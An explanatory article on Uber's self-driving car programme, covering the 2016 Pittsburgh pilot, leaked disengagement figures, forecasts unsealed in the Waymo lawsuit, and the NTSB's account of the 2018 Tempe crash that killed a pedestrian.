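# Uber's self-driving car programme, from the 2016 Pittsburgh pilot to the 2020 sale to Aurora

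## The Pittsburgh pilot: what Uber launched in September 2016

Uber is an American ride-hailing company whose app matches passengers with people who drive their own cars, and it keeps part of each fare. From 2015 to 2020 it also ran a programme to develop self-driving cars. On 14 September 2016 it began sending these cars to customers in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, always with an employee at the wheel. Its officials spoke of one day running the cars without that employee. Uber had still never run a service with nobody in the driver's seat when it sold the programme to Aurora, another developer of self-driving technology, in December 2020.

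The business case for self-driving cars was to save the driver's share of the fare. Uber lost $1.27 billion in the first half of 2016, mostly because of payments to drivers, according to MIT Technology Review's *What to Know Before You Get In a Self-driving Car* (2016). *Uber Debuts Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Toh, 2016) reported that the company planned to eventually replace many of its 1.5 million drivers with self-driving cars. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, expected that with no "other dude in the car" a ride anywhere would cost less than owning a vehicle, according to an article from Duquesne University School of Law.

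Kalanick also feared his rivals. When Carson asked him in August 2016 why he called the technology existential, in *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, he answered that if a competitor developed it first and ran a cheaper or better ride network, "then Uber is no longer a thing". On this argument, Uber had to build the technology whether or not it ever made money from it. He admitted that Uber was still catching up with companies that had started years earlier, and that the work required things nobody had yet invented. The savings were also less certain than they looked. Uber's drivers brought their own cars, but someone would have to own a fleet of robotaxis (self-driving cars that passengers hail), and Kalanick said he did not know who that would be.

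Uber founded its self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in February 2015 as the Advanced Technologies Center, later renamed the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). Roboticists at the city's Carnegie Mellon University had been building computer-driven vehicles since the 1980s. Uber announced a research partnership with the university and within months hired away 40 of its faculty, researchers and technicians, according to *Uber Rolls Out First Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Korosec, 2016); the Duquesne article gives a figure nearer 50. John Bares, who had run the university's robotics engineering centre until 2010, led the recruiting. By May 2016 ATG was testing a converted Ford Fusion on the city's streets.

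### How the cars worked

The most detailed public description of the technology is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash investigation report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report examines the version that ATG was running in March 2018.

Before any automated trip, staff manually drove a sensor-equipped car to record the lane markings, kerbs, signs, signals, slopes and buildings along a chosen route. ATG made a detailed map from the recording. The automated driving system (the sensors, computers and software that steer, brake and accelerate the car) would switch on only along a route mapped this way.

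During a trip, the system continually compared its sensor readings with the map to locate the car. It mainly used lidar for this, which measures the distance to objects with laser light. Lidar, radar and cameras together also detected things that weren't on the map, such as other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a forward camera read the traffic lights. MIT Technology Review counted seven lasers and twenty cameras on the 2016 Fusions. The 2018 Volvos carried one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras.

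Software then classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and predicted its path from its recent movement and a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the system adjusted speed or steering, usually gently enough to keep the ride smooth.

The safety driver, an employee in the driver's seat, was there to correct the system's mistakes. ATG's rules called for drivers to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. They could take control immediately by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. The system could also hand back control by itself, for instance at the edge of the mapped area or after a fault. Developers call each switch to human control a disengagement. William Whittaker, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist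 who had led the building of several of the university's vehicles, told MIT Technology Review that "edge cases", the rare and odd situations that no programmer has prepared the car for, remained unsolved.

### The launch

The pilot opened with four Ford Fusions. In August, Hutt's *Uber is rolling out its first self-driving cars* had described a fleet of Volvo sport-utility vehicles, with 100 due by the end of the year, but the Volvos were not ready. Uber invited its most loyal Pittsburgh customers to take part. They requested a ride in the usual way and, if a self-driving car was available, rode in it without charge. Two employees sat in front, a safety driver and an engineer who monitored the system. Pennsylvania law required someone behind the wheel of a self-driving car.

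Toh describes a Reuters reporter's ride of about an hour in one of the cars the day before. With nobody touching the controls, the car stopped at red lights, crossed a bridge, moved around a mail truck and slowed for a driver opening a door. Every few miles, though, the safety driver, one of two employees in the car, took control to let pedestrians cross, get through a construction zone or make a left turn across traffic. Company protocol called for these takeovers, so they are evidence of what ATG did not yet trust the system to do, which included more than the tasks it had tried and failed at.

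Other passengers had similar impressions. An AFP reporter, in *Testing the driverless Uber* (2016), put the average at one intervention every couple of miles and compared the car's driving to an 80-year-old grandfather's. Nobody had yet tested it in the snow and ice of a Pittsburgh winter. An Uber official thought picking up and dropping off passengers was the hardest problem, because the car looked for a completely safe place to park where a human driver would simply stop in the road. The reporter also noticed how easily the person at the wheel could forget to watch the road. A month later, the MIT Technology Review writer was in the driver's seat, in stationary traffic on a bridge, when the car began to edge into the oncoming lane and the engineer shouted to grab the wheel.

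Kalanick signed the launch statement with Anthony Levandowski, who took charge of the self-driving work when Uber bought his truck start-up, Otto, that summer. Robotics 24/7's *Self-Driving Uber Cars Hit the Road in Pittsburgh* reprints the text. They called the pilot "a big step forward" but said it was "still very early". Each car had a safety driver, they wrote, because it needed human help in many conditions, including bad weather. They expected a mix of human drivers and self-driving cars even after engineers had fixed such problems. They reminded worried drivers that cash machines had made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more people. They also predicted plenty of maintenance work on cars that would run day and night.

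Uber officials told AFP more bluntly that the goal was zero interventions and no technician in the car, though they gave no timeline (*Uber launches groundbreaking driverless car service*, 2016). The two positions are compatible if driverless cars take the easy trips and people drive the rest, but Uber drivers could not have learned from either how many trips would be left for them. AFP also noted that Uber was not the first in the world, because nuTonomy, a start-up in Singapore, had put six self-driving cars into service at the end of August.

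### San Francisco, Arizona and the end of passenger rides

In December 2016 Uber took the pilot to San Francisco, this time with Volvos. It again put two employees in each car, after its engineers had objected to a bolder plan. Uber had no state permit to test self-driving cars. When regulators threatened to revoke the cars' registrations, Uber pulled them off the road and trucked them to Tempe, Arizona (Government Technology, *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Breaks Million-Mile Mark in First Year*, 2017).

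On the cars' first day in San Francisco, one of them ran a red light. Uber blamed the human at the wheel. Two months later the New York Times, drawing on internal documents and two anonymous employees, reported that the car had been driving itself. According to Morris's (2017) summary of the findings, *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*, the mapping software had missed at least six red lights in the city. The episode affects how far to trust Uber's public account of its progress, since the company had wrongly blamed a person for a fault in its system.

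Arizona required much less of companies than California, the only state that made them file annual disengagement reports. Uber carried passengers in Tempe, and in March 2017 it returned to San Francisco, this time with permits. That month another driver's mistake left an Uber car on its side in Tempe, and Uber suspended testing for about two days. In Pittsburgh, it opened the service to all its users and added neighbourhoods. After a year, Uber counted more than 200 cars, a million self-driven miles and 30,000 rides.

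Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG recorded 37 crashes and incidents with the system in control, excluding the fatal Tempe crash that ended the period. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. These figures may make the system look better than it was, because the AFP reporter had noticed the car braking hard for no evident reason, which makes a car easier to run into. The NTSB does not say how often such braking played a part.

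ATG stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development and testing. It had just cut the crew in each car from two to one. In the same month, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving unit, announced that it had put cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo (2017) called these cars the world's first. The announcement was in a post marking its fleet's first four million self-driven miles.

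### How far from driverless

Since Arizona required no reports, outsiders know ATG's disengagement rates mainly from leaks. The technology site Recode obtained internal figures for the week ending 8 March 2017. Humans took over once every 0.8 miles for any reason and once every 200 miles to prevent a serious accident (Recode figures relayed in Morris, *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, 2017). That week, 43 cars drove 20,354 miles autonomously and gave about 1,080 rides (Recode passage in Slashdot, *Uber Nowhere Close to Having a Fully Autonomous Vehicle*, 2017). That averages about 19 miles per ride, which is long for a city trip, so much of the mileage was presumably testing without customers.

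These numbers work out to roughly 25,000 disengagements in a week, about 100 of them "critical". According to SiliconANGLE, ATG called a disengagement critical when the car would otherwise have hit a person or caused more than $5,000 of damage.

The distance between critical interventions showed no clear trend. MyJoyOnline gives the weekly figures from the start of February as 125, 50, 160, 115 and 196 miles. Each figure is based on thousands of miles of driving, so chance is unlikely to explain such large swings. New routes, new software or a change in how readily the safety drivers stepped in seem more likely causes. The distance between "bad experiences", such as jerks and hard stops, fell from 4.5 miles in mid-January to 2 miles.

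Commentators compared Uber's figures with those other companies had reported in California. Waymo had reported 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles for the year to November 2016, or one every 5,100 miles. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had reported about one every 54 miles. Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, called Google "5,000 times better than Uber", and CleanTechnica put the comparison in its headline, *California Stats Show Uber's Self-Driving Tech Is ~5,000 Times Worse Than Waymo's* (2017).

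The multiple is close to meaningless, because the two companies counted different things. Anand pointed out in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* that Waymo's cars switched out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year for reasons Waymo considered routine, and that Waymo's filing excluded these from its count. Uber's 0.8-mile figure included far more disengagements, though how many more is unclear. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* says the leaked figures exclude handovers at the end of a route, while Uber told Anand that its disengagements could include them. Uber's figure for critical disengagements is the closest equivalent to Waymo's, and using it shrinks the gap from more than 6,000-fold to about 26-fold. Even this comparison is rough, since Waymo's count was probably not confined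 to near-accidents.

Roads and the instructions given to safety drivers also affect the intervention rate. Many of Uber's miles were in central Pittsburgh. Anand found that in a single week in Arizona, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on one long straight road and 1.3 on a loop at the state university. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that ATG had run two groups of safety drivers around Phoenix. One group tested the cars in situations that would end in a crash unless the driver acted. The other carried customers and was encouraged to take over even just to spare them a sharp turn. The same software would produce different rates in the two groups. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) reasonably called disengagement reports "poor tools" for comparing companies.

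None of this helps Uber much on the narrower question of whether it could remove the safety driver, which doesn't depend on a comparison with anyone. A driverless car has nobody to make the critical intervention. Waymo estimated that an average American would take nearly 300 years to drive four million miles, or about 260 miles a week. At that rate, a car that needed rescuing every 200 miles would put that person in serious danger more than once a week. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US Department of Transportation on automation, warned Anand against reading too much into one week and thought that many of the interventions were just cautious. He still wanted to see "far better performance than these numbers suggest", consistently, before anyone removed the safety drivers.

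As of March 2018, Uber's cars were not meeting a target of 13 miles per intervention, according to the New York Times figures in Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. The article does not give the rate they reached, so ATG may have improved a good deal on its earlier 0.8 miles. Cruise had improved from 54 miles to more than 1,200 in its own California reports, and Waymo was at about 5,600. Uber's cars still had trouble beside large lorries and in construction zones, where the safety driver had taken the wheel on the Reuters ride eighteen months earlier.

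## The forecasts: what Uber predicted and what happened

In March 2019 a California court unsealed papers from a lawsuit against Uber, which included forecasts for its self-driving fleet. According to FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019*, Uber had planned to run 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019 and envisioned 75,000 vehicles in 13 cities by 2022. When the article came out, ATG had only a few cars on the road.

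These numbers came from scenarios, which are projections of what would happen if stated assumptions held. Uber's engineers worked towards separate internal targets, and the company also made some public promises. The scenarios had the largest numbers but were the weakest commitments, so quoting them as promises exaggerates how far Uber fell short.

### How the papers came to light

Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving project and in January 2016 co-founded Otto, a company that fitted trucks with self-driving equipment. Uber bought Otto that August at a reported valuation of $680 million. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential documents before leaving Google and that Uber was using trade secrets from them, mostly about lidar. Because the damages depended partly on what Uber stood to gain by reaching the market sooner,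 Waymo's lawyers obtained Uber's internal projections and questioned its staff about them under oath.

Much of that testimony is public because *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* (2017) quotes it. Uber's lawyers hired Bratic, an accountant, at $625 an hour to attack Waymo's damages claim, and he chose passages that would help Uber.

The trial opened in February 2018, but the companies settled after four days, so no jury decided how seriously Uber had taken its own projections. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 percent of its shares, worth about $244 million, and agreed not to use Waymo's technology, according to *Waymo, Uber end trade secrets theft trial with settlement* (2018). Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive the year before, said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber. In August 2019, after prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing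 trade secrets, Newcomer and Chang (2019) reported that Khosrowshahi thought "it sure looked like" Levandowski had taken information from Google.

### Project Rubicon

Rubicon was a model that ATG's data analysts used to explore how a self-driving business might grow. Its results depended heavily on how fast costs fell and the technology improved. Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, described it in his August 2017 deposition as "a set of knobs you turn". One version, from November 2015, had cars in 13 cities by 2022. Asked why 13, Meyhofer said he didn't know, and that the team might have assumed two cities or 300 in another run.

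In Bratic's report, the two vehicle totals appear only in a lawyer's question. The lawyer asked Meyhofer whether a breakthrough between May and September 2016 explained the change from 13,000 units in 2019 to over 75,000. Uber bought Otto between those dates, so a yes would have helped Waymo. Meyhofer answered that the analysts had changed their assumptions. The lawyer gave no year for the 75,000. If FreightWaves was right that it was for 2022, much of the increase could come from three more years of growth, and it would be weak evidence that Uber became more optimistic over the summer.

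Meyhofer said of the scenarios, "This isn't our roadmap." He had a reason to say so, since Uber would owe less if the projections meant nothing, but the analysts had said much the same before the lawsuit. Two of the three Rubicon presentations that Waymo's expert relied on included a warning in a red box that the results were "highly speculative", and the September 2016 version added, "Uncertainty is high; range is wide."

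That leaves open whether Uber had some other plan. Bratic, citing a deposition by Gautam Gupta, wrote that Uber had not yet planned a commercial roll-out because nobody knew what regulators would allow. Yet in its written answers to Waymo, Uber said that redesigning its lidar would not materially affect "the timeline for commercialization and rollout" of its technology. Uber could hardly have known that without at least a rough timeline.

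Some later accounts omitted this distinction. Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* quotes a Fast Company article that presents the Rubicon numbers as projections from "public and private presentations" and the 13 cities as something Uber "declared". The Mind Matters article then treats Meyhofer's testimony as proof that Uber did not believe its own claims. The presentations that Bratic cites were internal, and the people who prepared them had labelled them as speculation.

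### No safety driver by 2020

The Fast Company article also reported that Uber had said its cars would not need safety drivers by 2020. This date did not come from a scenario. In January 2016 John Bares, the roboticist who had recruited much of ATG's staff, met Levandowski and wrote in his notes that a day of Levandowski's advice "could save us months towards 2020", with each month worth $20 million. In his June 2017 deposition he explained that Uber then had a goal of running without a safety driver in 2020 and was spending $20 million a month to get there. (The transcript has "know safety driver", evidently a mishearing of "no".)

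That makes it an internal target, and a serious one, since Uber was spending at a rate of $240 million a year to meet it. FreightWaves put Google's annual spending on Waymo at more than $1 billion.

The business depended on meeting this target. Bratic put labour at about 70 percent of the cost of a ride service. With a safety driver in each car, Uber would have had to pay for both the driver and the equipment meant to replace the driver, so adding cars or cities would only have increased its losses.

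By 2017 people at Uber were less specific. Emil Michael, its former head of business development, testified that July that a car earning revenue without a safety driver was "still years away". That did not rule out 2020, but it suggests he did not expect Uber to meet that date. Uber missed the target by a wide margin. In September 2020, The Information reported that ATG's car could not drive more than half a mile without encountering a problem, as Peers recalled in *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business* when Uber sold the unit that December.

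### What Otto was supposed to add

Bares and his colleague Brian McClendon estimated that buying Otto would speed up Uber's self-driving work by 12 to 24 months. Bares later testified that he had believed in the benefit for only three or four weeks, starting in early January 2016. By the time the purchase went through in August, he expected it to be a setback. He said that Uber "never got any lasers out of it", that the trucks were a huge distraction, and that Levandowski's attempts to lead the staff disrupted them.

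Bares worked for Uber, which was trying to show that it had gained nothing from Levandowski, and he had watched Levandowski take over work he had helped to start. Still, the terms of the purchase give his account some support. Uber made almost all of the price depend on milestones towards a commercial service, with a fifth of the milestone payments tied to the laser. Lior Ron, Otto's other leading founder, testified in April 2017 that Otto had met none of the milestones, and Jur van den Berg gave similar testimony in an August deposition.

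Bratic inferred from this that 13 cities by 2022 was no longer realistic. That inference is a little too strong, because he doesn't say when the milestones were due and Uber had owned Otto for only a year. Ron himself had publicly predicted that Otto would have fleets of self-driving trucks on the road by early 2017. It never did, and Uber stopped developing the trucks in July 2018.

### The $1.69 billion slide

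During the weeks when Bares was hopeful, Ningjun Qi, a corporate development manager at Uber, used a version of the Rubicon model to estimate how much extra profit Uber would earn if it reached the market one or two years sooner. She discounted those profits to their 2016 value at 15 percent a year. According to *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017), a ruling on the damages evidence by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, her slide had two cases. In what she called the baseline, with 13 cities by 2022, arriving one year sooner was worth $836 million and two years sooner $1.69 billion. In the optimistic case, with 30 cities, the values were $1.585 billion and $2.61 billion.

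Michael Wagner, Waymo's damages expert, based his claim on this slide. Another Waymo expert had concluded that a single trade secret, a collection of situations for testing self-driving cars, saved Uber two years. Wagner looked up the value of two years in Qi's baseline case and arrived at $1.69 billion. He also offered a second calculation from Bares's notes, using $20 million a month for two years, which came to $480 million.

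Waymo's reading was somewhat persuasive. Qi made her estimate while Uber was deciding whether to buy Otto, a year before the lawsuit, when she had no reason to keep the number low. She also called 13 cities the baseline, which suggests that someone considered it a fairly ordinary outcome. But Waymo gained from treating Uber's hopes as realistic, even though, as a competitor, it had good reason to think success would be difficult.

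Bratic replied that Qi had never predicted a faster timeline. Qi testified that she had only worked out what one would be worth if it happened, and that her analysis "wasn't shared or used in really determining value". She hadn't subtracted the price of Otto. Bratic also argued that it made no sense for one secret to hold up the whole programme, because hundreds of engineers were working on other parts at the same time. The same slides put the value of Google's entire self-driving division at $2.1 billion, and Wagner was claiming about 80 percent of that for a single secret. Bratic thought Uber could have developed everything in dispute on its own for $605,000.

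His estimate was no more neutral than Wagner's. He based it on Uber's own figures for time and cost, and assigned no value to the test situations. He also made Qi's work sound more obscure than it was. He quoted her saying that, as far as she knew, nobody had reviewed the slides. But elsewhere in his report she recalls that Bares and McClendon disliked her analysis and that Bares told her, "This slide needs work," so they had evidently seen at least part of it.

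Judge William Alsup, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, excluded Wagner's testimony in November 2017, finding little in it beyond "grade-school arithmetic". He noted that if each secret had saved as much time as Wagner claimed, eight of them together would have saved nearly four years, whereas Qi had assumed that the entire Otto purchase would save one or two. But Alsup planned to let the jury see the slide, so that Waymo could "try to hold Uber to those sky-high numbers".

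On the public evidence, Bratic was right about the slide and Wagner was wrong. The slide was a rough calculation of what a head start would be worth, and nobody has shown that Uber used it to set its plans or the price of Otto. Its assumptions are still worth taking seriously, because Uber's own managers had suggested the one- or two-year gain, and Uber did go on to buy Otto. The settlement doesn't show which expert was right. It was about 400 times Bratic's figure and a seventh of Wagner's, and both companies also wanted to avoid the rest of the trial.

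### What Uber told the public

Uber was more careful in public, at least at first. Its officials gave no date for driverless cars when the Pittsburgh pilot began. The main exception was its partnership with Volvo, announced in August 2016, which aimed to have a fully autonomous car ready for the road by 2021.

In November 2017 Uber agreed to buy up to 24,000 Volvo XC90 sport-utility vehicles between 2019 and 2021. Clarke (2017), in *Uber Purchases 24,000 Volvos for Self-Driving Fleet*, relayed a value of $1.4 billion, or about $58,000 per car. Under the plan Uber would own the robotaxis itself, a question Kalanick had left open the year before. Huddleston (2017), in *Uber Exec*, quoted an executive in his headline as saying the company was "moving as aggressively as we can".

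The commitment was much weaker than one would expect from the number of cars. DW's *Uber getting its own fleet* (2017) described the deal as a non-binding framework. Fortune (2017) noted that Volvo had yet to build the cars and that ATG was still developing the system to drive them. Huddleston wrote that the purchases would start once the technology was perfected. According to Carsales, neither company said when or in which city the robotaxis would start work. Volvo also hedged, as the agreement left it free to supply others, and Autocar's *Volvo to supply 24,000 self-driving XC90s to Uber* reported that it planned to sell an autonomous XC90 of its own in 2021.

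Even so, the order makes it harder to dismiss Rubicon as a theoretical exercise. Fourteen months after the analysts' 75,000-vehicle scenario, Uber was negotiating for a fleet nearly twice the size of the 13,000 vehicles in their earlier scenario. Uber wanted to be able to build such a fleet, though it had not promised to do so.

Khosrowshahi went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018. He said he expected self-driving cars to be on the road within 18 months, by about July 2019, in real use rather than as a test. ATG had stopped carrying passengers two months earlier. In March, the New York Times reported that ATG was also working to a tighter internal deadline, a driverless service in Arizona by the end of 2018. At the time, its cars averaged less than 13 miles between interventions.

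After the Tempe crash in March 2018, Uber stopped testing in all its cities and no longer gave dates in its public forecasts. In its share prospectus of April 2019, it warned investors to expect a long period in which self-driving cars would handle some trips and human drivers most of them. Kalanick and Levandowski had also predicted a mixed fleet in 2016, but to reassure drivers. Raquel Urtasun, ATG's chief scientist, said in April 2019 that it was not clear when self-driving cars would arrive and that using them at scale would take a long time.

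| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATG analysts (Rubicon) | November 2015 | Self-driving cars in 13 cities | 2022 | Scenario | Uber sold ATG in 2020 |
| John Bares, describing ATG's goal | January 2016 notes, June 2017 testimony | No safety driver | 2020 | Internal target | Missed |
| ATG analysts (Rubicon) | May 2016 | 13,000 vehicles | 2019 | Scenario | ATG was testing a small fleet with safety drivers |
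| Lior Ron, Otto | 2016 | Fleets of self-driving trucks on the road | Early 2017 | Public promise | Missed; Uber ended truck development in 2018 |
| Uber and Volvo | August 2016 | A fully autonomous car ready for the road | 2021 | Public target | Uber left the field before the deadline |
| ATG analysts (Rubicon) | September 2016 | Over 75,000 vehicles | 2022, according to press reports | Scenario | Uber sold ATG in 2020 |
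| Uber and Volvo | November 2017 | Purchase of up to 24,000 cars | 2019 to 2021 | Non-binding agreement | No robotaxi fleet by the time of the sale |
| Dara Khosrowshahi | January 2018 | Self-driving cars in real use | About July 2019 | Public promise | Missed |
| ATG | Reported March 2018 | Driverless service in Arizona | End of 2018 | Internal target | Missed; testing in Arizona ended after the crash |

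### What outsiders expected

At the Pittsburgh launch, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said it would take at least another decade of research before many truly autonomous cars were on the road. "I don't think that Uber by any means has it in the bag," he told Reuters. Toh described industry executives as sharply divided, with some expecting fully autonomous cars within five years and others thinking they were decades away, and Uber's 2020 target put it among the most optimistic.

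Moore's university had good reason to be cautious. In 1995 its researchers built a minivan that crossed the United States driving itself about 98 percent of the time, mostly on easy highways. Aaron Steinfeld, a roboticist there, said that almost the entire field had been working on the remaining step ever since. Researchers who had spent two decades on that step would not assume that four more years were enough. Moore's forecast didn't specify clearly how many cars would count, but it was the better guide for Uber, which gave up after a little more than four years.

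Bratic also made forecasts, since he had to explain why Uber's future profits were too uncertain to count. He relied heavily on regulation, and wrote that it might be years, "if ever", before the rules let companies carry passengers without safety drivers. That soon looked wrong, because two months later Waymo had cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. Arizona's rules were no tighter for Uber, but its cars weren't ready.

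He also cited a Deloitte report that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety. ATG had driven about one million in its first year of carrying passengers. Waymo also fell short of that distance when it removed its drivers, after about four million miles.

Another of Bratic's warnings proved more accurate. In September 2017, he repeated what a speaker had told a US Senate hearing in March 2016: that sooner or later "someone is going to die in this technology" and that the death could set the field back. Bratic added that regulators might pull back if a death came early and drew enough publicity. Six months later, one of ATG's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

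## The Tempe crash of March 2018: how it happened and why

On Sunday 18 March 2018, one of ATG's Volvos was driving itself north along Mill Avenue in Tempe with only its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, on board. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

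Herzberg was crossing 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to that crosswalk, but the reservation also had a brick-paved X that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

The NTSB published its findings 20 months later. Its account of what the software did relies on ATG's data, though investigators checked the data on the car's speed and movements against Volvo's own recorders, and the two matched.

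### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The system tracked her from then on, but it kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
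| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
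| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her past positions to predict her path and treated her as a new object with no record of having moved. Its predictions also depended on the goal assigned to each class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane, but an "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the classification had held long enough to give her a short history, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane.

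Even if the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing path from a pedestrian's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

ATG's software did not account for jaywalkers, although the company had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Their training included motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians.

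At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in its path and the plan no longer worked. The system did not identify an emergency until then. The car had already begun to slow, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

### Why the car did not brake

ATG limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that time it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the safety driver could take over. The system did not alert the driver when this delay began.

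After the one-second delay, the system would brake as hard as its braking limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and start to slow down gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

A rough calculation, the author's own and not the NTSB's, shows how much the limits mattered. Assuming the car kept a constant speed of 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) until it braked, it had about 23 metres left when the system recognised the emergency. Stopping at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² takes 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, so even if the car had braked at that rate immediately, it would have hit her at about 15 mph.

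The 5 m/s³ limit on how quickly braking could increase made the car much less able to slow down before impact. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining. With deceleration also limited to 7 m/s², immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 34 mph. When the system's one-second suppression of braking ended, the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian.

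The car itself could brake harder. Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g at the site, enough to stop in about 21 metres, though a delay of little more than a tenth of a second would have used up the margin. But the car didn't need to stop completely to miss Herzberg, since slowing down would also have given her more time to walk out of its path.

ATG said it suppressed braking because the system might detect hazards that weren't there and make extreme manoeuvres for no reason. This was a sensible worry, given how often other drivers had already run into the backs of ATG's cars. It probably also explains why the system would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe, since it could be wrong when it calculated that a collision was unavoidable. ATG relied on the safety driver to tell a real emergency from a software error.

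The NTSB accepted that a brief pause could be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, which left the safety driver as the main protection. The driver had to notice the danger unaided, because the alert came too late to help.

### The safety driver

Vasquez was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that night. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

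The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's personal phone had distracted her. The car's camera recorded her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console, out of its view, before the drive and looking down towards that spot during it. It did not record what she was looking at, so the conclusion is an inference, though a strong one. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). She had earlier said that the work phone was on the passenger seat and the personal one was in her purse.

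The safety driver could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. The car was coming out of a bend when the radar detected Herzberg, and even an attentive driver might not have seen her immediately. But the road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that hard braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Investigators at the site found that visibility was much better than it appears in the dark dashcam video.

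People tend to stop checking a machine that usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times, and in the 39 minutes before the crash the car had prompted her to take over once. According to Wired, Google had seen the problem in 2013, when employees testing its cars on their commutes typed on their phones and even slept. Google ended the experiment within weeks.

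### The safeguards ATG had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record problems on a laptop. ATG then gave both jobs to the safety driver, who recorded problems on a dashboard tablet. ATG told the NTSB that the tablet made the work simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars.

Some employees heard that Uber's real aim in using solo drivers was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber told Wired that cost played no part. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the safety drivers, said ATG would typically have used a solo driver only with more mature software, and that his colleagues "were very uneasy". Two drivers whom ATG fired for taking photos with their phones said they would not have done it with a colleague in the car. One of them, Flavio Beltran, had designed the office poster that warned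 against using phones. Both men had lost good jobs and had reason to shift some of the blame, but the NTSB also thought a second person would have reminded the driver to focus on the job.

Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the footage, and usually only after someone reported a violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage. ATG still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the others. ATG therefore knew that some drivers used their phones, but because it mostly checked footage after complaints, the 18 cases don't show how common this was.

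ATG had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. ATG's drug-testing policy required a test after a crash, but nobody gave Vasquez one.

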